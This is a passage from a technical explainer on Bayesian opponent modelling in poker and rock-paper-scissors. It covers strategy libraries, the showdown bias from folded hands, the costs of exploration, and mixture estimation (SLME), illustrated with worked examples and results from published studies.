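The reply to a single average opponent is straightforward to compute. The modeller works backwards from the end of the hand, taking the average value wherever the opponent acts or a card is dealt, and choosing the most valuable action at each of the modeller's own decisions.

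### A library of 1,000 random strategies

Southey and colleagues used a prior for Leduc hold'em that covered every possible strategy rather than a short list of named styles. At each information set, the probabilities of folding, calling and raising followed an independent Dirichlet distribution with all three parameters equal to 2. An exact Bayesian best response under this prior would have taken too much computation except in small games with few observations. Before each match, they therefore drew 1,000 strategies at random from the prior, then weighted each by the likelihood of the hands played under it, so that the record was again matched against a finite library.

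Each match lasted 200 hands, and the results are averages over 1,000 matches. When the opponents were also random draws from the prior, all three Bayesian methods did well and won similar totals. MAP and Thompson's response reached their long-run winning rates within ten hands, while the Bayesian best response was more erratic and took longer. All three clearly beat a version of Vexbot, the frequency-counting program, adapted to Leduc hold'em. The researchers acknowledge that this was the most favourable test possible, because the prior described the population of opponents exactly.

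In another test, against an equilibrium player, one of the 1,000 strategies had nearly all the posterior weight after fewer than 20 hands. From then on, the three methods gave almost the same reply, because Thompson's response nearly always picked that strategy and the Bayesian best response gave it most of the weight.

Such fast agreement on one strategy does not show that the match was right. A thousand random strategies would almost certainly include neither the equilibrium nor a strategy close to it at all 468 of a player's information sets. One of them, by chance, fit the first few hands better than the rest, and its lead grew quickly because likelihoods multiply. The researchers note that a larger sample would lessen the effect.

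In a third test, the opponent was Vexbot, which changes its play as it learns. The Bayesian best response did substantially worse than the other two methods. The researchers tentatively suggested that the posterior did not settle on one strategy, so the method tried to respond at once to several strategies that called for very different replies. They drew no firm conclusion, because all their methods assume a static opponent.

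### Which reply works best?

Later experiments compared the three replies in smaller games. Ganzfried and Sun used a game in which the opponent receives a king or a jack and bets either $10 or $1. The modeller always holds a queen and calls or folds. To simplify the analysis, they assumed that the modeller never sees the opponent's card or learns a hand's result during the match. Ganzfried used Kuhn poker against 100 random opponents, with the modeller as first player and showdowns visible. In both cases, the opponents came from the same prior as the sampled strategies. The table gives average winnings per hand, in dollars for the queen game and chips for Kuhn poker.

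| Game and number of sampled strategies | Equilibrium | MAP | Thompson | Bayesian best response | Best response to the true strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen game, 1,000 samples, 25 hands | −0.375 | −0.266 | −0.300 | −0.007 | 0.498 |
| Queen game, 10 samples, 25 hands | −0.375 | −0.266 | −0.284 | −0.163 | 0.498 |
| Kuhn poker, 10 samples, 3,000 hands | 0.173 | 0.537 | 0.547 | 0.557 | 0.576 |

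The Bayesian best response came first among the three each time, but its lead was larger when the modeller could learn less. In the queen game, the bets alone reveal little about how the opponent plays each card, so many strategies remain plausible and committing to one of them works badly. An exact calculation over the whole prior, without sampling, won about zero per hand at every stage, so it too gained nothing from the additional observations. In Kuhn poker, the showdowns provide much better evidence, and the three methods finished within 0.02 chips of one another.

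The number of samples also matters. With only ten sampled strategies in the queen game, the Bayesian best response worsened from −0.066 at the start of the match to −0.313 after 100 hands. Ganzfried and Sun attribute this to sampling noise. The weight probably shifted to whichever of the ten strategies best fitted the bets, even if it mispredicted the cards behind them.

The Kuhn poker figures are higher than the first player's equilibrium result, a loss of 1/18 of a chip, because random opponents play very badly. Under this prior, they fold the king half the time on average.

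### Ten numbers for Texas hold'em

In Texas hold'em, an independent prior at each information set is useless, because a player will almost never meet the same information set twice. A modeller who sees the opponent bluff once would learn only about their bluffing with those exact cards after that exact betting. The modeller therefore needs a prior that relates decisions in different situations.

Southey and colleagues had a poker expert design one. It builds a complete strategy from ten numbers, five describing how the opponent plays and five describing how the opponent thinks the modeller plays. Each set of five consists of:

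| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r₀ | how much of the other player's range of hands a hand must beat before the player opens the betting |
| r₁ | the same threshold for raising after a bet |
| b | bluffing frequency, as a fraction of the equilibrium frequency |
| f | folding frequency, as a fraction of the equilibrium frequency |
| t | how often the player sets a trap by playing a strong hand slowly |

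The expert chose a mean and a variance for each parameter, and the program drew its 1,000 strategies from the resulting normal distributions.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two possible opponents, equally likely at first. One bluffs half as often as an equilibrium player and the other twice as often. If a showdown then reveals a bluff, the weights become 20% and 80%, because the second opponent was four times as likely to make it. This one observation raises the expected bluffing frequency from 1.25 to 1.7 times the equilibrium frequency, in every situation and with every hand. But the expert's assumption may be wrong, since someone who bluffs often before the flop might not do so on the river.

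The results were less impressive than in Leduc hold'em. The researchers tested only Thompson's response, over 280 matches of 200 hands. Against opponents drawn from the expert's prior, it did about as well as Vexbot, with a small advantage late in the match. They suggest that 200 hands may be too few to find a good model in such a large game, and that a substantial advantage may require stronger links between situations. Because the opponents again came from the prior itself, the test is weak evidence of how well the method would do against people, whose habits may not fit the expert's ten numbers.

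### Where profiles come from

Writing profiles by hand is only one option. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys methods that treat another agent as one of several known types. The types may come from an expert, earlier encounters, historical data, or a program that generates plausible behaviours for the task. One method in the survey compares each new agent with the stored types and adds a new type if none is close enough, up to a fixed limit.

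Southey and colleagues suggest similar sources for poker, namely better expert models, logs of human play and approximate equilibrium strategies. Logs are especially useful if they include the folded cards, because the modeller can then count actions at each information set directly. Bard, Johanson and colleagues (2013), in *Online Implicit Agent Modelling*, built models of earlier poker programs in this way. Their logs contained more than 8.4 million hands with all the cards visible, according to Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022) in *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*.

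Bard and colleagues computed a reply to each of these models in advance and chose a small portfolio of replies. During play, their agent estimated how much each reply would earn against the current opponent, rather than which model the opponent matched. They chose this approach because two-player limit hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets, far too many to estimate during a match, whereas a portfolio of four replies needs only four estimates. The drawback is that the agent never explicitly predicts what the opponent will do next. The method would have won the part of the 2011 Annual Computer Poker Competition that rewarded exploiting weak opponents.

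Identification is fast when the library contains the opponent's actual strategy. Nguyen and colleagues tested a Bayesian best response with a library of 48 strategies for Leduc hold'em against opponents who used one of them. They measured each model's regret, the expected payoff lost by best-responding to the model instead of to the true strategy. After five hands, the regret was below 7% of what a player would lose by assuming that the opponent chose every action with equal probability.

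Each additional profile requires more computation. Updating its weight takes only one multiplication after each hand, but the modeller also has to work out what the profile predicts, which takes time if the profile is complicated. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) therefore recommends keeping the number of profiles small, and suggests giving each one adjustable parameters so that it covers a range of behaviour. Southey and colleagues use ten numbers in much the same way for poker.

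### How much depends on the prior?

A prior can be wrong in two ways, by describing the wrong players and by being too confident. Hoehn and colleagues tested both in Kuhn poker, against an opponent who called with 17% of queens and bluffed with 20% of jacks. Their program estimated these two probabilities directly instead of matching the opponent to a profile. It started from either 2 or 20 imaginary observations of each. One prior set the calling rate at 50% of queens, and a worse one set it at 70%. Over 200 hands, the weak priors did clearly better than the strong ones, and the strong version of the worse prior did worst. But they also point out that a few unlucky hands can override a weak prior, which is a disadvantage when the prior is good.

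Ganzfried and colleagues ran a larger test, extending Bayesian matching to three-player Kuhn poker, which adds an ace to the deck and has each player ante one chip. Their program faced ten agents that students had written for a class project and three that played exact equilibrium strategies. The student agents ranged from hand-written rules to neural networks, and some may have changed their play during a match.

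The program had no data on any of these opponents. For each opponent in each of the three seats, it drew ten strategies from a Dirichlet prior centred on an equilibrium strategy, so its library was in effect a set of random variations on good play. For the first 100 hands of each match, it played an equilibrium strategy and updated its weights. After that, it played a best response to its current model of the two opponents.

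Each match lasted 3,000 hands, and every group of three agents played ten matches in each of the six seating orders, with the same cards. The modelling program came first, winning an average of 0.048 chips per hand. The three equilibrium agents won 0.037, 0.035 and 0.030, and the best student agent won 0.034. The standard errors were at most 0.0006, so luck is unlikely to explain the program's lead. That lead was 0.011 chips per hand over the best equilibrium agent, or about 33 chips per match.

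The researchers then replaced the prior with an uninformed one, in which every Dirichlet parameter was 2, and kept everything else the same. The program went from winning 0.048 chips per hand to losing 0.054, and finished second to last.

The same kind of prior, also with ten sampled strategies, had worked well in two-player Kuhn poker, but the opponents in that experiment really were random. Most of the students' agents were competent, and ten random strategies were unlikely to include anything similar. Bayes' rule still divides all the weight among the available strategies, however poorly they fit, so the program probably played best responses to strategies its opponents were not using.

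Results were similar whether the program started exploiting the opponents at once or after 200 hands, and whether the sampled strategies were more or less varied. The program also raised any action probability below 5% in the prior's central strategy to 5%, so that no action was ruled out. Setting this minimum too high led to very poor results. The program averaged action probabilities separately at each information set, which could have worsened its results slightly, because this method is not exact in a game where a player who checks may have to act again.

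Sampling more strategies improved the results substantially, but it soon takes a lot of computation because the program has to account for every combination of strategies its opponents might be using. With ten strategies each, two opponents give 100 combinations, and the nine opponents at a full poker table would give a billion.

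## How do hidden cards distort the record?

Because folded cards stay hidden, the simplest way to learn how an opponent plays each card is to count only the hands where the cards were shown, but this biases the record.

### Counting only the showdowns

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker bets in 90 hands, regardless of the card they hold. The opponent is the tight player described above, who calls with every king, 10% of queens and no jacks. On average, the hands divide as follows:

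| Opponent's card | Hands | Folds (card hidden) | Calls (card shown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Queen | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| King | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Kings make up a third of the opponent's cards but 91% of those shown at showdown. The showdowns also make it look as if the opponent always calls with a queen, because it called with all three queens shown and the 27 it folded stayed hidden. A modeller who relied on the showdowns would stop bluffing with the jack, although a bluff gains an average of 0.35 chips more than a check. A longer record would not help, since 900 hands would show 30 queens, and the opponent would have called with all of them.

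Larger games have a milder form of the same bias. An opponent reaches a showdown only with hands it did not fold earlier, so the hands revealed there are stronger on average than the hands it was dealt.

The modeller's own folds also hide cards. When the first player checks with a queen, an opponent who checks behind with a jack always reaches a showdown, but one who bluffs with a jack does so only if the first player calls. The visible jacks therefore make the opponent seem to bluff less often than it does. *The Effectiveness of Opponent Modelling in a Small Imperfect Information Game* (Hoehn, 2006) corrects for this by dividing each count by the chance of seeing the card. In one example, the opponent has shown five jacks after checking and three after bluffing, and the first player has called nine of 12 bets. Three visible bluffs at a calling rate of 75% suggest about four bluffs in total,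 so the estimated bluffing rate is 4/9 instead of 3/8.

The odds of the deal can be used in a similar way to estimate which cards the opponent folded. Suppose the first player bets the king nine times, and the opponent calls once with the queen and folds eight times. About half of the opponent's nine hands should have been queens, so the estimated calling rate with the queen is 1/4.5, or 22%. In short records, this method can give impossible answers. If the first player bets the king four times and the opponent calls three times with the queen, the expected number of queens is only two, so the estimated number of folded queens is −1. Hoehn replaces such negative numbers with zero.

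These corrections need at least one action that sometimes reveals the card. Ganzfried notes that in live poker the loser of a showdown may often discard their hand without showing it, whereas online both hands are typically visible. If a modeller never sees the cards behind either of two actions and divides the observed actions among the possible hands in proportion to each hand's probability, every hand gets the same action frequencies. Hoehn suggests keeping the ratios between hands from the initial estimates, but then any difference between strong and weak hands comes from the modeller's assumptions, not the data.

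### The likelihood of a folded hand

Bayes' rule can use folded hands without guessing how many of each card there were. For a showdown, as described above, Southey and colleagues multiply the probabilities that a strategy assigns to the opponent's actions. If the actions are b₁ to bₖ and the cards are D, the likelihood is proportional to

P(b₁ | D) × P(b₂ | D) × … × P(bₖ | D),

where each factor also depends on the public cards and the betting so far. If the cards stay hidden, the likelihood is proportional to the sum of this product over every hand the opponent could hold:

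Σ P(b₁ | D′) × P(b₂ | D′) × … × P(bₖ | D′).

The sum leaves out any hand containing a card the modeller can see. On the river in Texas hold'em, the modeller cannot see 45 of the cards, so the opponent could hold any of 990 two-card hands.

The multiplication has to come before the sum, because a single hand must account for all of the opponent's actions. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to have a strong hand or a weak one, and bets, then folds to a raise. The strategy under consideration bets 90% of strong hands and folds 10% of those to a raise. It bets 30% of weak hands and folds 80% of those to a raise. The probability of the whole sequence is

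½ × 0.9 × 0.1 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.8 = 16.5%.

Averaging each action separately would give a 60% chance of a bet and a 45% chance of a fold, which multiply to a 27% chance of both. That is much too high, because players who bet usually have strong hands and seldom fold them.

### The modeller's own card is evidence

Even with the correct likelihood, a modeller can't recover information that the folded hands don't contain. For example, two opponents who play second in Kuhn poker might both never bet the queen after a check, but differ in how they bet their other cards. The honest bettor bets every king and one jack in five, while the backward bettor bets every jack and one king in five.

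The first player holds the queen, checks, and folds to every bet. The opponent must have the jack or the king, with equal probability, so both opponents bet

½ × 1 + ½ × 1/5 = 60%

of the time. However many of these bets the first player folds to, the folded hands leave the odds between the two opponents unchanged.

The two bettors call for opposite replies to a bet, though. When the honest bettor bets, the card is the king five times in six, so calling earns an average of 5/6 × (−2) + 1/6 × 2, or −1.33 chips. Folding is better because it loses only one chip. Against the backward bettor the proportions are reversed, and calling earns an average of +1.33 chips. A first player who folds to the backward bettor therefore gives up 2.33 chips on average each time.

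The hands in which the first player holds a different card separate the two opponents:

| First player's card | Opponent's possible cards | Honest bettor bets | Backward bettor bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | queen or king | 50% | 10% |
| Queen | jack or king | 60% | 60% |
| King | jack or queen | 10% | 50% |
| All hands | | 40% | 40% |

Each bet that the first player faces while holding the king multiplies the odds that the opponent is the backward bettor rather than the honest one by five, and each bet faced while holding the jack divides them by five. This evidence is available even before the first player calls and sees the opponent's card. A single counter for all three cards would lose it, because both opponents bet 40% of the time overall. The timid player and the jack-bettor in the earlier library also had identical overall betting counts, and sorting the bets by the first player's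 card would distinguish them too.

In Kuhn poker, a check can reveal the opponent's strategy even sooner. If the first player holds the queen and both players check, the hand goes to a showdown. The honest bettor always shows a jack here and the backward bettor always shows a king, so one such hand is enough to tell them apart. In Texas hold'em, checking before the river only leads to another round of betting, and the hand may still end in a fold.

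### Differences that no observation can reveal

A modeller cannot tell some pairs of opponent strategies apart, whatever strategy it plays, because each observation is as likely under one as under the other. Nguyen and colleagues call such strategies observationally equivalent.

Two strategies can produce the same record if they differ only in situations that never arise. For example, two players who act first in Kuhn poker might both always bet the king, but if they checked it and faced a bet, one would call and the other would fold. Since neither checks the king, the difference never appears in the record.

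Strategies can also differ in how they depend on information that stays private. Nguyen and colleagues tested their methods on Deal or No Deal, a bargaining game in which two players divide a set of items. Each player has one of three equally likely valuations, which the other player never sees. Suppose one opponent accepts a certain offer only with the first valuation, and another accepts it only with the second. Both accept the offer a third of the time, and the modeller receives the same items whichever opponent accepts. If the two opponents otherwise act alike regardless of valuation, they are observationally equivalent.

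Failing to separate such opponents costs the modeller nothing, provided that the modeller learns their own payoff at the end of each play. To see why, let o be everything the modeller observes in one play, including the payoff u(o). The probability of o is a(o) × f(o). The first factor, a(o), is the product of the probabilities with which the modeller chose their own actions. The second, f(o), depends on the opponent and on chance. It is the sum, over all the hidden possibilities consistent with o, of the probability of the deal times the probabilities of the opponent's actions. The modeller's average payoff is therefore

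Σ u(o) × a(o) × f(o).

Two observationally equivalent opponents have the same f(o) for every o, so any strategy the modeller chooses earns the same against both. A best response to one is therefore a best response to the other, and mistaking one for the other causes zero regret.

The argument fails if the modeller doesn't see the payoff, as in the queen game above. An opponent who bets $10 with every king and $1 with every jack then looks exactly like one who does the reverse, but the modeller should call $10 bets only from the second.

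In ordinary poker, the modeller does not have to recover every folded card, because a fold gives the same payoff whatever the cards were. *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (2018), a paper on computing strategies that satisfy given conditions, builds a method on this fact. The method uses two sets of frequencies: how often the opponent's play reaches each point in the betting while the modeller holds a given hand, and how often it reaches a showdown. With enough data, these are sufficient to exploit the modelled opponent fully.

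A modeller can estimate such frequencies only for situations that arise in play. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker never bets. An opponent who never calls with the queen then looks identical to one who always does, because neither ever faces a bet. The first player could tell them apart by betting, so they are not observationally equivalent. Confusing them matters because, compared with checking, bluffing with the jack gains half a chip on average against the opponent who folds the queen and loses one chip against the opponent who calls with it.

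For this reason, the long-run guarantees that Nguyen and colleagues prove require sufficient exploration, meaning that the modeller plays each possible sequence of their own actions with an average probability that stays above some fixed positive number. A strategy that always gives every legal action some chance meets this condition.

### Vexbot and the folding trap

Vexbot, the Alberta program that combined frequencies from several levels of detail, shows how a modeller's own habits can deprive it of evidence. Billings and colleagues designed it to search the tree of possible continuations and calculate the expected value of each betting option. *Opponent Modelling and Search in Poker* (Schauenberg, 2006) describes a similar program that learns from play how often the opponent takes each action and how likely the program is to win if the hand reaches a showdown.

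The search works backwards from the end of the hand, like the best-response calculation described earlier. If a player has folded, the payoff is known. At a showdown, the program multiplies the possible payoffs by its estimated chances of winning and losing. Schauenberg describes a variant called miximix, in which the program mixes its actions instead of always choosing the best one.

In Kuhn poker, suppose the program has checked with a queen and faces a bet. If p is its estimated chance of winning a showdown, calling is worth 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 chips, and folding is worth −1. The program should call whenever p is above 1/4.

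Suppose instead that the opponent is the maniac, who bets every jack and every king after a check, so the true value of p is 1/2. There is still a 1 in 16 chance that the first four bets the program calls all come from kings. If that happens and the program estimates p only from past showdowns in this situation, its estimate will be zero and it will fold to the next bet. Folding produces no showdown, so the estimate stays at zero and the program keeps folding, at a cost of one chip per bet.

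Southey and colleagues identified this trap when they ran Vexbot against an equilibrium player in Leduc hold'em. They explain that Vexbot can form a model that no real strategy could match, such as an opponent who always has the winning hand at a showdown. Once such a model makes Vexbot fold, it can't make the observations that would correct the mistake. The trap was not disastrous in their experiment, where Vexbot did only slightly worse than the Bayesian programs.

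The folded hands contain evidence against the false belief, but only a method that connects betting frequencies to the cards can use it. Suppose the maniac bets 20 times in a row after the program checks the queen. An opponent who bets only kings would need to be dealt the king every time, which has probability (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million. In a Bayesian model, the same strategy has to explain both the bets and the showdowns, so this record would count heavily against the kings-only opponent. A program that estimates how often the opponent bets separately from what they hold when they bet can predict that they will always bet and always have the king, although the deal makes this impossible.

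A prior on the showdown result would also help. If the prior were equivalent to ten imaginary showdowns, five of them wins, four real losses would lower p only to 5/14, or 36%, and the program would keep calling. Alternatively, the program could call occasionally even when folding is better according to the model. Against someone who really bets only kings, each such call loses one additional chip.

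### What does exploring cost?

Hoehn and colleagues measured the cost of such exploration in Kuhn poker, in short matches, usually of 200 hands, against opponents who never changed their strategy. The modeller always played first. At the start of each match, it followed a fixed exploratory strategy and estimated how often the opponent called with the queen and bluffed with the jack. It then stopped learning and played a best response to those estimates for the remaining hands.

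The safest way to explore is to use one of the first player's equilibrium strategies, but some of these reveal far more about the opponent than others. In one of them, the first player never bets and so learns nothing about when the opponent calls. In Hoehn's later experiments, a best response to the random opponents would win 0.056 chips per hand, but exploring with this strategy led to replies that won only about 0.01, even after hundreds of hands. Equilibrium strategies that bet the king at least half the time led to much better replies.

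Hoehn calculates which member of the family gathers the most balanced evidence. Let g be the probability of betting the king, so that the first player bets the jack with probability g/3. The first player gets certain evidence about calls by betting the jack when the opponent has the queen, because a fold then reveals the card. This happens with probability 1/6 × g/3 = g/18 per hand. Certain evidence about bluffs comes from checking the king when the opponent has the jack, which happens with probability (1 − g)/6. These probabilities are equal when g is 3/4, but each kind of evidence then appears in only one hand in 24, or about eight times in a 200-hand match. The remaining evidence comes from hands in which the opponent's card may stay hidden.

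The modeller can learn faster by giving up the safety of equilibrium play. The balanced exploratory strategy in these experiments bets every jack, calls every bet after checking a queen, and bets half of all kings, which forces as many showdowns as possible. In the worst case it loses 0.417 chips per hand. Its actual cost depends on the opponent, as two of Hoehn's test cases show:

| First player's strategy | Opponent calls 80% of queens, bluffs 29% of jacks | Opponent calls 25% of queens, bluffs 67% of jacks |
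|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | −0.056 | −0.056 |
| Balanced exploration | −0.262 | 0.063 |
| Best response | 0.038 | 0.097 |

Suppose the modeller explores for 50 hands and then plays the best response for the other 150. Against the frequent caller, exploring with an equilibrium strategy earns about +2.9 chips in total, while balanced exploration earns −7.4. Against the frequent bluffer, balanced exploration does better, earning 17.7 chips to the equilibrium strategy's 11.8. The modeller would already need to know the opponent to choose the better method.

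Some exploration costs chips but reveals little of use. Hoehn also had the modeller play second, and tried a strategy that sometimes checked the king after a check, giving up a possible extra chip to see the first player's card. This strategy produced worse models than an otherwise identical one that always bet the king. The checks revealed more about how the first player played jacks, but removed chances to see whether the first player would call a bet with the queen. More recently, random exploration raised regret in a Leduc hold'em test by Nguyen and colleagues.

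Hoehn and colleagues also tried a portfolio method like the one described earlier, which scores replies instead of estimating the opponent's strategy. Their algorithm, Exp3, chose among the six possible best responses and one equilibrium strategy, picking higher-scoring replies more often but giving every reply some chance. After 900 hands it still hadn't reliably found the best reply, and it did worst against five of the six test opponents. Hoehn suggests it may be more competitive in large games.

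Learning from only a few hands can give worse results than not learning at all. Hoehn's modeller started with an estimate that the opponent called with half of all queens and bluffed with half of all jacks. Against an opponent who actually called with 75% of queens and bluffed with 80% of jacks, the response to this estimate won 0.096 chips per hand, close to the maximum of 0.100. After eight hands of learning, the average dropped to 0.060, because unlucky early observations led to a bad response in 23% of the trials. After 20 hands, it had recovered only to 0.077.

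The best time to stop exploring varied little. Hoehn and colleagues found that switching at hand 50 worked well against all six opponents and in matches of 100, 200 or 400 hands. Hoehn later found that the best time was often nearer hand 30 with the costlier exploratory strategies. The modeller's estimates were still rough at that stage. Even against one of the easier opponents, it needed about 200 hands to get close to the maximum winning rate, and the others took several hundred. But a rough estimate was usually enough to beat equilibrium play. When the modeller explored with one of the better equilibrium strategies and switched near hand 50, the expected result of a 200-hand match was above the equilibrium average in about 70% to 95% of trials.

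## What if the opponent fits no known profile?

A longer record improves a rough estimate, but it doesn't help if no profile in the library fits the opponent. Ganzfried calls a modelling method consistent if its model approaches a static opponent's true strategy as the number of plays grows. Two rock-paper-scissors examples prove that a Bayesian best response with a finite sample of strategies is not consistent. The only unknown in rock-paper-scissors is the opponent's probabilities, so hidden cards don't cause the failure.

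### Two ways to miss the true strategy

In the first example, the opponent throws rock 80% of the time, paper 10% and scissors 10%, written (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The library holds three sampled strategies: (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The model is always a weighted average of these three, so its probability of rock can't exceed 0.5, the highest in the library, and can never reach the opponent's 0.8.

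In the second example, the library could describe the opponent perfectly. The opponent throws rock, paper and scissors equally often, and the three samples are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Giving each sample a weight of one third reproduces the opponent's strategy exactly. But suppose the opponent has made each throw k times. The likelihood of the record under (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) is (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4)ᵏ, or 0.032ᵏ. Under the other two samples it is 0.018ᵏ and 0.030ᵏ. With equal priors, the posterior weights are:

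| Throws | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 30 | 65.5% | 0.2% | 34.3% |
| 150 | 96.2% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The weights are correct before the first throw and get worse with every batch of evidence.

This happens because a profile's likelihood is the product of its probabilities over the whole record. Each posterior weight is therefore the probability that the opponent used that one profile every time. The hypotheses don't include an opponent who uses all three in turn, so no amount of data can raise the probability of that possibility.

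In the long run, the weight goes to the profile with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. If the opponent chooses action a with probability p(a) and the profile predicts q(a), the divergence is

Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a)).

This divergence measures how much log-likelihood the profile loses per play, on average, compared with the true strategy. In the second example the divergences are 0.049, 0.241 and 0.070, so the closest profile, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), wins. The same thing happens throughout Bayesian statistics. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues explain in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) that when the true model is not on the list, Bayesian averaging ends up selecting the single closest one.

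Adding more profiles to the library only partly solves the problem. Ganzfried points out that in rock-paper-scissors, adding the three pure strategies (always rock, always paper, always scissors) would make every possible strategy a mixture of profiles. Larger games have far too many pure strategies for this. A player in Leduc hold'em has 468 information sets with at least two actions at each, and therefore at least 2⁴⁶⁸ pure strategies, or about 10¹⁴¹.

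Pure profiles also make the second problem worse. Once the opponent has thrown both rock and paper, "always rock" and "always paper" each have a likelihood of zero. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* gives an example with only two such profiles, where the posterior becomes zero divided by zero once the opponent has played both actions.

### What does a wrong model cost?

A wrong model of the opponent may still lead to a best reply. In the first example, the posterior settles on (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, the best reply to that model is paper, with an expected payoff of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per throw. Paper is also the best reply to the real opponent, where its expected payoff is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. In the second example, the best reply to the model is scissors, with a predicted payoff of 0.2. The real expected payoff is zero, but it would be zero for any other reply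 too.

The cost appears when different profiles call for different replies. Suppose the opponent uses one of two profiles, a rock-heavy one (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and a paper-heavy one (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and tosses a coin before each throw to decide which. The opponent's overall strategy is then (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). It is still static, because the coin never changes. The payoffs per throw are:

| Reply | Against rock-heavy | Against paper-heavy | Against the real opponent |
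|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.70 | −0.35 |
| Paper | 0.70 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Scissors | −0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

The modeller should always throw paper. But if its library contains only these two profiles, each rock multiplies the odds of the rock-heavy profile by eight, each paper divides them by eight, and scissors leaves them unchanged. A lead of just two throws for rock or paper gives the corresponding profile 98% of the weight.

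The lead is a random walk, so the posterior swings between near-certainty in one profile and near-certainty in the other. A Bayesian best response throws paper when rocks are level or ahead and scissors when papers are ahead. Averaged over many long matches, this earns about half of the available 0.35. Earnings vary a lot between matches, because random walks tend to stay on one side for long stretches. In about one long match in five, papers are ahead at least 90% of the time, and the modeller earns almost nothing.

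*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* discusses an earlier fix, the sum posterior, which adds up the probabilities a profile gives to the opponent's recorded actions instead of multiplying them. In the coin-tossing example, it correctly gives each profile half the weight. But it can be wrong even when the library contains the opponent's exact strategy. Suppose the opponent always chooses action A, and the library holds one profile that always chooses A and another that chooses A half the time. Each play adds 1 to the first sum and ½ to the second, so the weights stay at two thirds and one third however long play continues. The paper proves that the sum posterior works if every profile is deterministic and no two profiles choose the same action, but poker profiles randomise and overlap.

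### Estimating a mixture of profiles

Nguyen and colleagues propose Strategy Library Mixture Estimation (SLME), which keeps the library but changes what the weights mean. A profile's weight is now the proportion of plays in which the opponent uses it. They model the opponent as drawing a profile at the start of each play, with fixed probabilities, and following it until the play ends.

Let q(t, m) be the likelihood of play t under profile m. In poker, this already includes the sum over the cards the opponent might have held. Under ordinary Bayesian matching, the probability of the whole record is

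Σₘ prior(m) × [q(1, m) × q(2, m) × q(3, m) × …].

Under SLME, with proportions π(m), it is

[Σₘ π(m) q(1, m)] × [Σₘ π(m) q(2, m)] × [Σₘ π(m) q(3, m)] × …

The sum over profiles is now inside the product, so different profiles can account for different plays. SLME searches for the proportions that maximize this second expression.

If the modeller knew which profile the opponent had used in each play, they could simply count. Since they don't, SLME uses expectation-maximisation, a standard method for problems with a missing piece of data. It starts from equal proportions and repeats two steps. The expectation step calculates each profile's responsibility for each play, meaning the probability that the opponent was using that profile:

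r(t, m) = π(m) q(t, m) / Σₖ π(k) q(t, k).

This is Bayes' rule applied to one play at a time. The maximisation step then replaces each π(m) with the average of r(t, m) over all plays.

Suppose the coin-tossing opponent has made 100 throws: 42 rocks, 48 papers and 10 scissors. Ordinary Bayesian matching favours the paper-heavy profile by 8⁶, or about 262,000 to 1, so the modeller throws scissors and earns nothing. The first iteration of SLME, starting from π = ½ for both profiles, goes as follows:

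| Throw | Count | Likelihood, rock-heavy | Likelihood, paper-heavy | Responsibility of rock-heavy | Count × responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 42 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8/9 | 37.3 |
| Paper | 48 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1/9 | 5.3 |
| Scissors | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/2 | 5.0 |
| Total | 100 | | | | 47.7 |

The new proportion for the rock-heavy profile is 47.7/100, or 0.477. A second iteration gives 0.466, and the process converges to 0.457. The model is then (0.42, 0.48, 0.10), which matches the observed frequencies. The best reply to it is paper, as it was after the first iteration, and paper earns 0.35 per throw against the real opponent.

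In rock-paper-scissors, plain counting would have produced the same model. The library becomes useful when cards are hidden, because each profile also predicts how the opponent plays each card. For example, the opponent who calls 30% of bets made with the king, and so calls about 60% of the time with the queen, fits no single profile in the earlier library of tight, equilibrium and loose players. A mixture of 57% loose and 43% equilibrium does fit, and so does one of 71% loose and 29% tight. We can't tell from the data which mixture is right, but both predict the same calls.

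### When is the mixture guaranteed to work?

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the SLME calculation always converges to a mixture with the highest possible likelihood, as long as every observed play is possible under at least one profile. They also prove that with M profiles, the average log-likelihood per play after k iterations is within ln M/(k + 1) of the maximum. With 48 profiles, 100 iterations bring it to within 0.04.

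The other result applies to opponents they call representable, meaning that some mixture of the profiles gives everything the modeller might observe the same probability as the opponent's strategy does. The opponent doesn't have to use any one profile in the library. Against such an opponent, the model's predictions approach the truth and its regret approaches zero, provided that the modeller explores enough and the number of iterations grows with the record.

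This solves the second of Ganzfried's examples, where giving each sample a weight of one third reproduces the opponent's strategy, but not the first. In the first, SLME, like Bayesian matching, puts all the weight on (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), because giving any weight to the other two samples would lower the likelihood.

A mixture can't be more extreme than the profiles in it, and a poker player can easily be more extreme than any profile in a small library. For example, no mixture of the first section's five Kuhn poker profiles matches the opponent who bets only the jack after a check and calls only with the king. The jack-bettor is the only profile that never bets the king, so a mixture that matched this opponent's betting would have to consist entirely of jack-bettors. But the jack-bettor calls with half of all queens, and this opponent never calls with a queen. Against opponents that no mixture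 of library profiles could match, SLME did no better in Nguyen and colleagues' tests than a model that assumed random play.

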